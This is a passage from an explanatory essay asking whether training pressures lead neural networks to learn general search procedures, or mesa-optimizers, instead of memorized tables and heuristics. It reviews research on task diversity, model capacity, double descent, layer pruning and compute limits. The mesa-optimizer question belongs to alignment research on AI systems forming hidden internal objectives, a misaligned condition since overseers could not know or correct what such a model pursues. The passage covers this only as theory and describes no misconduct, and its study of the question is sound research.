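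This explains why a general solution can appear first and later disappear. The memorizing predictor is penalized once for its extra complexity, but its advantage in loss accumulates throughout training. Early on, the penalty is larger, so the network generalizes. The accumulated advantage soon exceeds the penalty when there are few tasks, but with many tasks this may not happen until long after any practical run would end. If the two predictors become so similar that ΔL approaches zero, N* grows without limit and the general solution lasts.

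With α = 0 and β = γ = 1, the crossover is the difference in length divided by the difference in loss. This is the break-even formula from the two-part sum of Marty and colleagues, with the memorizing predictor as the longer but more accurate candidate. In the compression argument, the break-even depends only on the number of tasks. The break-even in these experiments also depends on how long training lasts, so a set of tasks varied enough to produce a general method after 40,000 steps may no longer be varied enough after a million.

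Wurgaft and colleagues tested the predicted crossover times in the urn setting, training networks for 2 million steps on 256 tasks and 10 million steps on 512. The time to crossover grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. But the last two crossovers they observed did not match the formula, because the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than it predicted.

### How strongly the networks penalized complexity

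The fit also suggests that the networks behaved as if they preferred simpler solutions, but much less strongly than the plain count of bits in the compression argument would imply. When the researchers left out the exponent β, so that every bit counted in full, the formula penalized complexity far more than the transformers did. If β were 0.5, a gap between 10,000 and 2,500 bits would count as a gap between 100 and 50.

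The preference was even weaker in networks with a wider multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, and the networks memorized more. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that extra width or depth in a small transformer raised the number of tasks needed for a general solution, but extra width made no difference in their larger transformer. A stronger L2 penalty on the weights lowered the number of tasks needed but also made the networks' predictions worse.

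The compressed size of a predictor's code isn't always a good guide to how simple the predictor is for a transformer. In three of the classification maps, networks trained on few items memorized them more than the formula predicted. The code for the memorizing and generalizing predictors compressed to about the same size, but storing a few items was apparently much easier for the network than copying labels from its input. The researchers corrected the fit by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five in those three maps. The overall fit doesn't depend on this correction.

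Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* by measuring complexity in the trained network itself. They trained two-layer transformers on regression tasks like those of Raventós and colleagues and measured the local learning coefficient, the count of effective parameters from singular learning theory. At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks memorized, those trained on at least 362 used something close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 were in between. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached ridge regression before turning towards memorizing.

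The complexity of ridge regression doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The measured complexity of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks, and overtook that of ridge regression at around the point where transient generalization began. With fewer tasks, memorizing was both simpler and more accurate, and the networks learned to memorize without generalizing first. The compression argument predicts this kind of crossing between a table and a general method, and here it appears in real networks, with complexity measured without choosing a programming language. The results fit the argument less well beyond 32 tasks, where the complexity of the memorizing networks stopped rising, although each further task should add something to store. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those networks had only partly learned the memorizing solution.

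### Does the general solution last?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that training on varied tasks does select for general optimizers over heuristics once there are enough tasks. The threshold for their smaller transformer lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it didn't move when they trained the model for four times as long. Networks trained on more tasks than the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended.

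Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this conclusion because it rests only on the distance to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and the memorizing predictor at the same time, but approached the memorizing predictor faster. These networks were still generalizing after 100,000 steps, but Wurgaft and colleagues take this trend as evidence that every network in their experiments would probably memorize eventually, although it might take extremely long. In other runs with a constant learning rate, the movement towards memorizing levelled off before it was complete.

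Carroll and colleagues found the same conflict between theory and experiment. According to singular learning theory, enough data always favors the more accurate solution, so the networks should eventually have replaced ridge regression with it. With 362 or more tasks, they never did. The researchers did not settle why. The networks may have lacked the capacity to memorize, trained for too short a time or lost their ability to change. Or gradient descent may differ from the Bayesian process that the theory describes.

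A study of Markov chains suggests that there are two thresholds with different causes. In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a fixed pool of chains with ten symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized without ever learning the best general solution. With more, they learned the general solution and later replaced it with memorization. The general solution lasted longer as the number of chains approached about 7,000, roughly in proportion to

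1/(7,000 − number of chains)².

By this formula, it lasts four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000. Gibson and colleagues infer that it lasts indefinitely beyond 7,000. No finite experiment can confirm this, but a separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks memorized, put the limit at about 5,000.

They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. To use a memorized chain, the network has to summarize the input as a list of numbers that identifies the chain, then turn that list into the right predictions. In a simplified version of this mechanism, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the list. Removing one layer from the part that turned the list into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten. Limited capacity could also explain why Carroll and colleagues' networks never left ridge regression.

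The lower threshold seems to depend on whether the general solution or memorization starts to predict well first, because whichever does receives more of the later training. The general solution takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorization slows down as chains are added. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing only the learning of the general solution, which roughly doubled the threshold. They also told the network which chain each sequence came from, which sped up memorization and raised the threshold tenfold.

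The slowdown experiment left the length of both solutions unchanged, so the shift must have come from the speed of learning. More tasks can therefore produce a general solution by delaying memorization, without the preference for short descriptions that the compression argument relies on. The two explanations overlap, though, because memorization probably slows down for the same reason its description gets longer, which is that there is more to store.

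| Study | Tasks | Number of tasks at which the general solution takes over | Whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression | 16,384 to 32,768 in the larger network, 2,048 to 4,096 in the smaller | Yes, above the threshold |
| Carroll and colleagues | Regression | 362, with 182 and 256 in between | Yes in the experiments, no in the theory |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns, regression, classification | Rises with the length of training | Probably not, unless the two predictors become nearly identical |
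| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 94 | Not below about 7,000, probably yes above |

The studies agree that training on more tasks favours the general solution, and that near the threshold number of tasks a model can learn this solution and then lose it. Their thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they are defined differently. Raventós and colleagues looked for the number of tasks above which more training stops promoting memorization, while the lower threshold, for Markov chains, is the number at which the general solution first appears.

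### What counts as variety

Researchers can calculate the course of training in very simple networks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) derived exact equations for how a single attention layer learns regression with ten inputs. When they trained the layer on 10 prompts, each a set of examples followed by a question, its training error fell almost to zero while its error on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell steadily. But each prompt had its own task, so the second network had both more tasks and more data.

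*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) varied the number of tasks and the number of prompts separately, using tasks with a nonlinear relation between input and output. It compared two single-layer designs. The design that applies a fixed nonlinear transformation before attention could achieve lower error on the training tasks when there were few of them and plenty of data. The design that learns its nonlinear step after attention typically needed fewer prompts to reach low error. The balance between memorizing and generalizing depends on the network's design as well as on the tasks, so a threshold found for one network may not hold for another.

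The number of tasks is only one measure of variety. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses a different measure for transformers that learn linear functions, and also finds a shift from a specialized solution to a general one. Raventós and colleagues point out that, for language, it isn't clear how to divide the training text into tasks and count them.

All these networks are tiny compared with current language models, and their tasks have few possible solutions. Wurgaft's formula compares only two. Realistic training also allows cruder rules, such as following walls in a maze. The Markov chain experiments include a mild example. Early in training, the networks predicted each symbol from its overall frequency and ignored the order of the symbols. This rule works on new chains as well as old ones, but not very accurately. A formula for realistic training would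 have to include many such partial solutions, and training might next produce one of them rather than the best general method.

The general solutions in these experiments are also statistical estimators. Ridge regression solves equations, the urn predictor counts balls, and the classifier copies labels. The experiments are good evidence that task variety favours general methods over stored answers, but none of these methods chooses between plans.

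### Do transformers run gradient descent on their input?

A transformer could still arrive at an estimate like ridge regression by a kind of search, if it started with a guess and adjusted it to fit the examples. Gradient descent works this way. Suppose it starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of size r to reduce the squared error on n examples. The weights become

w = (r/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

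and the prediction for a new input x is

(r/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the average of input times output is 5. A step of size 0.4 gives a weight of 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6, which is correct.

A simplified "linear" attention layer can calculate this sum in one pass. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs in proportion to how well the inputs match. Several papers have used this to specify parameters that would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its input. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues connected the idea to mesa-optimizers in a 2023 paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*. Raventós and colleagues cautioned that same year that researchers still needed to test whether trained transformers match these constructions.

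In the simplest case, training does lead toward the one-step formula above. The single attention layer that Bai and Huang studied compares inputs using a matrix. If this matrix is a multiple of the identity, and the layer makes no other use of the examples, its output is exactly that formula. With enough training prompts, the learned matrix became more and more like the identity. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification and to the softmax attention used in ordinary transformers, and proposes that these transformers may learn a version of gradient descent with a more flexible measure of similarity.

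Larger transformers seem to use other methods as well. Plain gradient descent typically shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor at each step, whereas Newton's iteration roughly squares it, so a relative error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* argues that trained transformers improve their estimates from layer to layer at the faster rate. Both methods approach the same answer, so researchers have to examine a network's intermediate layers to tell them apart.

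For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues traced the flow of information through the network and found mechanisms other than gradient descent. The general solution looks for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next. The memorizing solution summarizes the whole sequence to identify which chain produced it. When the researchers replaced one sequence's summary with that of a second sequence, the network made predictions based on the second sequence's chain. Gradient descent is therefore at most one of several procedures behind in-context learning.

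A network that does perform gradient descent on its input may or may not be a mesa-optimizer. A single step from zero is a fixed calculation that compares no alternatives, like the direct formula for fitting a line. Many steps would be search in Vendrov's sense, but the pattern of updates alone doesn't show that the network has the internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Any such objective would be to fit the examples in the current input, and it would have no effect once the network moved on to the next input.

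## Does a very large network still need to compress?

The networks in the task-diversity experiments were small, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider ones memorized more. A network with a trillion parameters might hold so many answers and narrow rules that it never has to replace them with a general procedure. Lack of room forces a network to compress only when the stored material exceeds what it can hold. If there are N cases and each stored answer takes b bits, that means

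N·b > C,

where C is the network's *capacity*, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits each one can store. The earlier break-even, N = S/b, marks the point where a general procedure becomes shorter than a table. This condition marks the point where the table no longer fits, which may come far later.

### What a trillion parameters can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount a model had memorized was the total number of bits in the sequences minus the number needed to encode them with the model's help. As the training set grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million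 parameters memorized at most roughly 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences.

Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the smallest transformer that could learn every fact in a random set. On the larger sets, that transformer stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The paper also cites an earlier measurement of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

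At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most about 20 million parameters, so this figure extrapolates their result to a model 50,000 times larger. The comparison below would hold even if the figure were ten times too high or too low.

| Stored item | Bits each | How many fit |
|---|---|---|
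| Maze route of 100 moves | 200 | 18 billion |
| Fact whose answer is one of 100 million names | 27 | 130 billion |
| Rule as long as the wall-following program | 800 | 4.5 billion |
| Chess position with a yes/no verdict | 1 | 3.6 trillion |

This is a lot of room for storing facts. Basareh and colleagues cite an estimate that about a trillion parameters would be enough to memorize all of Wikidata, a large public database. They add that the networks behind this estimate stopped training well before they reached their full capacity, so a smaller network might be enough.

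In the maze example, the path-finder is shorter than a table of routes once there are at least 21 mazes, but the network could still hold the table for up to 18 billion mazes. It could hold wall-following with stored exceptions, at about 20 bits per maze, for up to 180 billion. Below those limits, the network would use the path-finder only if something other than lack of room favoured it.

Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so a complete table with one bit for each would need a network more than 10²⁷ times as large. Limited capacity therefore rules out complete tables in games and other domains where the possibilities multiply, but it doesn't rule out heuristics. A rule such as "don't leave the queen where a pawn can take it" covers a vast number of positions, and the network has room for billions of such rules.

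A network also doesn't need a complete table to do well in training. If training visited three trillion positions, the network could still store one bit for each. That table would fail in new games, because most games soon reach a position that no earlier game contained. If training keeps generating new games, stored positions rarely come up again, so memorizing them barely improves the score, whatever the network's size. But new games favour any method that works on new positions, including good heuristics as well as search.

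### When the data outgrow the network

Even large language models have too little capacity to memorize all their training text. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put a typical training loss at about 2 nats per token, or roughly 3 bits. At that loss, recording the text exactly would take roughly 3 bits per token in addition to the model's predictions. For the whole training text, that is about 45 trillion bits, or about 1,500 times the model's capacity.

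So a model of this kind can't store all of its training data, and some pressure to compress remains. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized small datasets completely. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each passage and its predictions on new text improved. The researchers suggest that a network without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples.

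Basareh and colleagues tested whether networks exploit shared structure when their capacity is limited. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does. In another, a third of the facts each followed from two others, as "grandmother of" follows from "mother of" and "parent of". With 360 facts or more, learning these datasets took a smaller transformer than learning the same number of random facts, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, structured facts needed as large a network as random ones, which suggests that ordinary training can miss a shorter description of the data even when capacity is limited.

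A toy experiment suggests that repeated structure in the data can by itself make a network switch from storing examples to learning general features, without pressure from limited storage. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained networks to compress inputs with 10,000 possible features into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks stored individual examples when the training set was small, but switched to storing a handful of features and ignoring the rest when it was large. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, reasoned that if limited storage caused the switch, a stronger penalty on large weights should make it happen earlier. The penalty made no visible difference. The networks switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, whether features were common or rare. The pattern was less clean in networks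 with more than two hidden numbers.

In a full network, shortening a procedure also frees room to store other things. Replacing a table of 1,000 maze routes with the path-finder saves 196,000 bits, enough for about 7,000 facts of 27 bits each. But a trillion-parameter network has room for 130 billion such facts, and the next ones added would be obscure and rarely useful. So there is only a very small pressure to merge a few rules into one procedure, unless the rules take up a large share of the network.

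### Double descent

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues that simplicity still matters in large networks, and so still favours mesa-optimizers. His argument rests on *double descent*, a pattern that can appear when researchers enlarge a network while keeping its training data fixed. Error on new examples first falls, then rises to a peak near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the network can just fit every training example. Beyond that size, error falls again.

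The peak comes roughly where N·b equals C. Smaller networks have to compress because the data don't fit. Larger networks could store everything, yet they do better on new examples than a network with just enough capacity to store the data.

A small linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the model has to output 1 for a single training example, whose only feature is 0.1. Its weight must be 10, so it outputs 4 for a new example whose feature is 0.4. Now add a second feature that equals 1 in both examples. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training example exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.1 and 0.99, and gradient descent finds it if both weights start at zero. Its sum of squares is just under 1, compared with 100 for the single weight, and its output for the new example is about 1.03.

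Adding features can't make the smallest exact fit larger, because the old fit is still available with the new weights set to zero. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) attributes the effect in neural networks to parameter volume, which matters most once many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. It also claims that larger networks can take less total memory to store after training than smaller ones.

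Hubinger reasons that the training data can't explain why one perfect fit does better on new data than another, so the bias of the training process must explain it. If that bias is roughly towards simplicity, larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones.

This inference has the same weakness as the earlier arguments from small weights. The two-feature model has smaller weights than the one-feature model, but its description isn't shorter. Double descent is evidence that some preference improves large networks' results, but it doesn't show that the preference is for short programs.

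### Do large models get past the peak?

Readers of Hubinger's post disputed how often double descent happens. One pointed out that it appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. Developers commonly end training once results on held-out data stop improving, and performance then rises steadily with network size. On this view, greater flexibility and a better bias both help at every size, with no sudden change from one to the other. Another reader accepted that the effect was real in some situations but was not convinced that it occurred in most realistic ones.

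Later work mostly supports the doubters. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, and suggest that early stopping and other regularization may be why. A related effect, in which error rises and then falls again during a single training run, also depends on the setup. Stephenson (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found that it requires a certain amount of noise in the data, and Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, removed it by adjusting how fast different layers learn.

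Language models show double descent when training repeats the same text many times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the loss rose at around 200 passes through 100 million tokens and then fell again. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports a similar peak when a tenth of the training data was heavily repeated text. In one case, 1,220 repetitions reduced a model's performance to that of a model about half its size.

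Hubinger limited the argument to networks with zero training error and accepted that, short of that point, larger networks can be more complex than smaller ones. Normal pre-training makes roughly one pass through far more text than the network can store, and the training loss stays well above zero, so these models never meet the argument's condition.

In later stages of training, the data may be small enough for the model to memorize. Suppose developers fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each. At 3 bits per token, the solutions contain 150 million bits, about half of one percent of the model's capacity. The model could memorize them all, so what it learned would depend much more on its bias.

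Another reader asked whether double descent would still occur if researchers averaged the predictions of many sets of parameters, weighted by their probability given the data, instead of using just one set. Hubinger suspected that a Bayesian process could produce the effect too. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) approximated this averaging by adding noise to gradient descent and combining the networks it passed through. The pronounced peak disappeared. When they gave the training examples random labels, the loss from ordinary training at the peak was about four times that of the averaged version, which stayed close to the loss from assigning equal probability to ten classes.

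The peak therefore seems to come largely from committing to one setting that fits the noise. This undermines double descent as evidence for a special regime in which simplicity begins to dominate, but a preference for simplicity could still operate at every network size.

Finzi and colleagues offer evidence about network size that doesn't depend on zero training error. They used a model's training curve to estimate an upper limit on the information in the model. If the loss averaged 3.2 bits per token over the whole run and ended at 3.0, for instance, the model absorbed at most about 0.2 bits per token. Across the Pythia models, open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, this limit grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A network four times as large could have absorbed only about twice as much, even though it trained on four times as much text. At the sizes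 they tested, however, counting 4 bits per parameter gave a tighter upper limit. The training-curve limit would become the tighter one only beyond about 20 billion parameters.

### How much of a network can go?

If training had compressed a network as far as possible, removing any part of it should do damage. Early tests suggested that much of a transformer was dispensable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tested removing one layer at a time and found that only removing the first layer noticeably worsened the model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were less affected.

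Such results could arise because neighbouring layers do overlapping work, or because later layers compensate for a missing one by correcting the signal that reaches them. Measuring final accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The overlap also varies within a network. According to *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), skipping layers after the 25th in the language model Qwen3-8B had little effect. Accuracy collapsed when the model skipped or repeated a block that started before the sixth layer and ended after it. Running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy.

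Recent studies have found much less redundancy in reasoning than in simple prediction. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from one model and found that its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined slowly. Its accuracy on competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to solve dropped sharply after they removed one layer and was close to zero after they removed a tenth of the layers. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples didn't restore the ability.

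Accumulating errors could explain part of this contrast. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%. Accuracy on a one-step test would barely change, but the chance of completing a 200-step problem without a mistake would fall from 82% to 13%.

But accumulation isn't the whole explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked models for the first token of the answer to arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing one layer near the middle of a Llama model caused large drops in accuracy, even though the model had to produce only one token. In other models, removing certain layers led to code with unmatched brackets.

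The same researchers removed a quarter of Llama's layers and then trained the pruned model on answers from the intact version. It recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution. They also retrained all the parameters of pruned models on school mathematics problems. Llama improved from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

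*Distillation*, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, has limits too. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it kept 49% of the original's performance on mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test.

### Vendrov's twofold limit

In the 2022 debate with Wentworth, Vendrov used distillation as evidence against the parameter-volume argument. Vendrov argued that if simple solutions leave most parameters free, distillation should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by 10 to 100 times. In practice, models shrank only about twofold before their performance fell sharply, so Vendrov concluded that most of the parameters had to be essential.

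Another participant replied that a solution with half its directions free would already cover a very large region of parameter space. In the earlier 20-switch example, a policy that leaves 10 switches free has 1,024 settings, compared with one for a policy that fixes them all. The participant added that free directions need not line up with individual parameters. Suppose a network's output depends only on u + v, with u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so one direction is free, but deleting either parameter changes the output. This explains why pruning can fail in a network with many free directions. It applies less well to distillation, because the smaller network learns its parameters from scratch.

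Since 2022, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score on some benchmarks has fallen by much more than a factor of two. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on broad benchmarks such as MMLU. The older model's skills evidently didn't need 70 billion parameters, although the newer model isn't a compressed copy of it, and much of the gain comes from better designs and training methods.

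On obscure facts, by contrast, Li found that accuracy rose with the number of parameters and that newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The open models tested had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and the questions included the year in which a little-known institution was founded. Storing a founding year takes about 9 bits even if the model can guess the rough period, and no method can derive it. A model may therefore need most of its parameters for facts and far fewer for general procedures, which would limit how far the model can be distilled whether or not those procedures are compact.

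Developers can also shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Finzi and colleagues report that 3 or 4 bits per parameter, instead of the usual 16, is a reasonable compromise. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. So most of the digits in a trained network seem to hold little information, even where the parameters are necessary.

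### Two readings of redundancy

Redundancy can count for or against the compression argument. If a network has learned the same function in several places, training has put little pressure on it to merge the copies, which counts against the argument. Parameters that can change freely without affecting the output count in its favor, since the parameter-volume argument predicts them for a simple solution.

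*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the second reading. It proves that the λ log n penalty for a solution's learning coefficient is also roughly the extra length of an actual code for the network and its data. Solutions that fill more of parameter space need less precision to specify, so they get shorter codes. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with a higher estimated coefficient were generally harder to compress. When the models were compressed by reducing numerical precision, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. As before, though, simplicity for a particular network design doesn't guarantee a short program.

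Removing parts together can help distinguish the two readings. If two layers contain copies of a function, either one can be removed, but removing both destroys the function, whereas two idle layers can be removed together without harm. In the pruning studies, removing one layer often did little damage, while removing a quarter of the layers did a great deal. That suggests overlapping work rather than large idle regions, although many small, unrelated losses could add up to the same result.

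Volume alone doesn't easily explain this kind of overlap. In the 20-switch example, suppose a function works if either of two separate groups of 8 switches is set correctly. Of the roughly one million settings, 8,176 work, but only 16 of those have both groups right. Picking working settings at random would therefore almost never produce two copies. Gradient descent might do so more often, because it adjusts all the layers at once and can push several of them towards the same useful function.

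Arithmetic and bracket matching, by contrast, are sensitive to the loss of single layers, which suggests that the network has no spare copies of these functions. But this doesn't show that either function is a compact algorithm. The narrow arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found are concentrated in the middle and later layers, so deleting one of those layers would remove many of them at once.

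### The genome as a narrow channel

The usual example of an optimizer that produced another optimizer is evolution, which produced humans who plan. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues that this example doesn't carry over to neural networks, because evolution had to encode the brain's design in the genome, whose limited capacity favours short descriptions. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no comparable limit.

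The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits. A brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Listing them all, even at one bit each, would take more than 16,000 times as many bits as the genome can hold. The genome therefore has to contain general rules for growth and learning. The trillion-parameter network can hold 600 times as much information as the genome, and training can use all of that capacity to specify the finished network.

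One reader thought that Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck, because humans would hardly have succeeded without planning. Vendrov replied that human success owes more to language and imitation than to planning, because they let people accumulate knowledge over generations.

The comparison also depends on what corresponds to the genome. A brain's connections change throughout life, and what a person learns doesn't have to fit into DNA. The genome is therefore more like the code that sets up and trains a network, which is also short. Finzi and colleagues point out that only a design and a random seed are needed to specify an untrained network, and the rest of the information in the trained network comes from the data. So the genomic bottleneck is a reason to expect the learning method to be compact, but not what it learns.

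The weights themselves would face a similar bottleneck only if training sent them through a channel much smaller than the network. Vendrov suggests this could happen if developers spread training over many machines with slow connections between them.

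## Does search cost too much to run inside a network?

Even a network with plenty of room to store a search procedure has limited computation to run it, and a direct policy might make better use of that computation. Many networks also have to learn a separate copy of a step for each repetition, so a procedure that is short as a computer program may take up a lot of room in a network.

### A fixed budget

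Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov suggests that people find this measure natural because it resembles how they write software. A programmer's time usually costs more than a computer's, so programmers look for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. That program is usually some form of explicit search with a simple objective.

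Gradient descent works within different limits. Developers fix the size and shape of the network in advance, and training adjusts its parameters to give the best approximate answers. Vendrov's illustrative network has at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million operations each, or 5 billion operations in total, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If judging one plan takes 500 million operations, the network can compare ten plans but has no operations left to generate good ones. A network that doesn't search could use all 5 billion to construct a single plan. Search is worthwhile only if the best of the ten plans is better than that single plan.

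This kind of training doesn't reward speed. Vendrov points out that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed, so a network gains nothing by leaving layers idle. Search is therefore a disadvantage only when it displaces other useful computation. The objection that search takes too much computation is stronger the more a network's tasks strain its capacity.

Rohin Shah raised a similar objection in the 2022 exchange with Wentworth. A model with 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best. It might consider ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the optimization happens in choosing which plans to propose. Measured in bits, as in the delegation argument, finding the best of 10¹⁰⁰ plans takes about 332 bits of optimization. Comparing a million plans supplies about 20, so the process that proposes the plans has to supply the other 312.

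Another participant agreed with Shah about proposals but thought that comparing some plans would still help. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan. But the network has to judge plans before carrying them out, and if its estimates have a correlation of only 0.4 with true quality, the gain falls to 1 standard deviation. Comparing 1,000 plans instead of 100 raises it only to 1.3. Limited compute therefore favours comparing a few good candidates over searching widely.

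Heuristics can also make a wider search feasible. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. If a heuristic leaves two options per step, about a million plans remain, and if it leaves 1.5 on average, about 3,300 do. One reader of Vendrov's post expected networks to learn many such heuristics to search much more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that networks might already do something like this, but wouldn't call the process very search-like, because the search itself would be only a tiny part of it.

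This dispute is partly about words, but it matters for the compression argument. If a network relies mostly on heuristics, they probably take up most of its description, with the short search program adding little. Wentworth's two answers, relaxation and heuristics shared between goals, would keep that description short. Shah accepted that the objection that search takes too much compute doesn't clearly apply to Wentworth's recursive design.

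Search displaces no better policy in Vendrov's randomized mazes, which have no shortcuts, but even there it has to fit within the network's budget.

### One loop, many layers

Search procedures usually repeat the same few steps. A program and an ordinary feed-forward network, in which signals pass through each layer once, would arrange the maze path-finder's work differently:

- Program: read the map → number the next squares → if the exit has no number yet, go back and repeat → trace the route.
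- Feed-forward network: read the map → layer 1 numbers the squares one step away → layer 2 numbers those two steps away → … → layer 50 numbers those 50 steps away → trace the route.

The program contains the numbering step once, but the network has to learn it in 50 places. Suppose the step takes up 1,000 of the path-finder's 4,000 bits. The network's version then takes 3,000 + 50 × 1,000 = 53,000 bits, so it breaks even with a table of 200-bit routes at 265 mazes instead of 20. The network also fails if the exit is too far away for its layers to reach, whereas the program can repeat the step as often as necessary.

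*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, an essay from 2025, presents this as an oversight in the compression argument. Most programming languages have a compact way to write loops, but a feed-forward network doesn't. The essay contrasts this with biology, where loops come easily. A cell can use one gene to make the same protein many times, and a neuron can fire over and over. A single mutation can therefore add a structure that acts repeatedly throughout an animal's life, while gradient descent would have to produce matching steps in many layers.

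A transformer layer does reuse its parameters, applying the same ones to every token. But it processes the tokens in parallel, so the result of one application doesn't feed into the next. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one still needs a new layer for each step.

| Design | Copies needed to run a step 50 times in sequence | Where the repetition happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one forward pass | 50 | In successive layers |
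| Network whose layers share parameters | 1 | In successive uses of the same layer |
| Recurrent network | 1 | As the network moves along its input |

Sharing parameters solves the loop problem by making the search short to describe again, but a 50-step search still takes 50 steps to run. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that recurrent networks, and others with access to a wide range of computations, seem more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search, which weakens the implicit penalty on slow procedures.

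An ordinary network can sometimes avoid long loops by doing more work in parallel. In a maze of 400 squares, it could store the length of the shortest known route between every pair of squares and repeatedly join routes end to end. Each round doubles the length of route it can find, so nine rounds cover 512 steps, which is enough for any maze of this size. There are about 80,000 pairs, and trying every midpoint for each takes about 32 million additions and as many comparisons per round. Storing the distances takes about 90 kilobytes. This search would fit within Vendrov's illustrative budget, but the same search on a much larger maze would not. The calculation shows that small searches can be feasible, but not that training would find them.

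### Can a network afford the copies?

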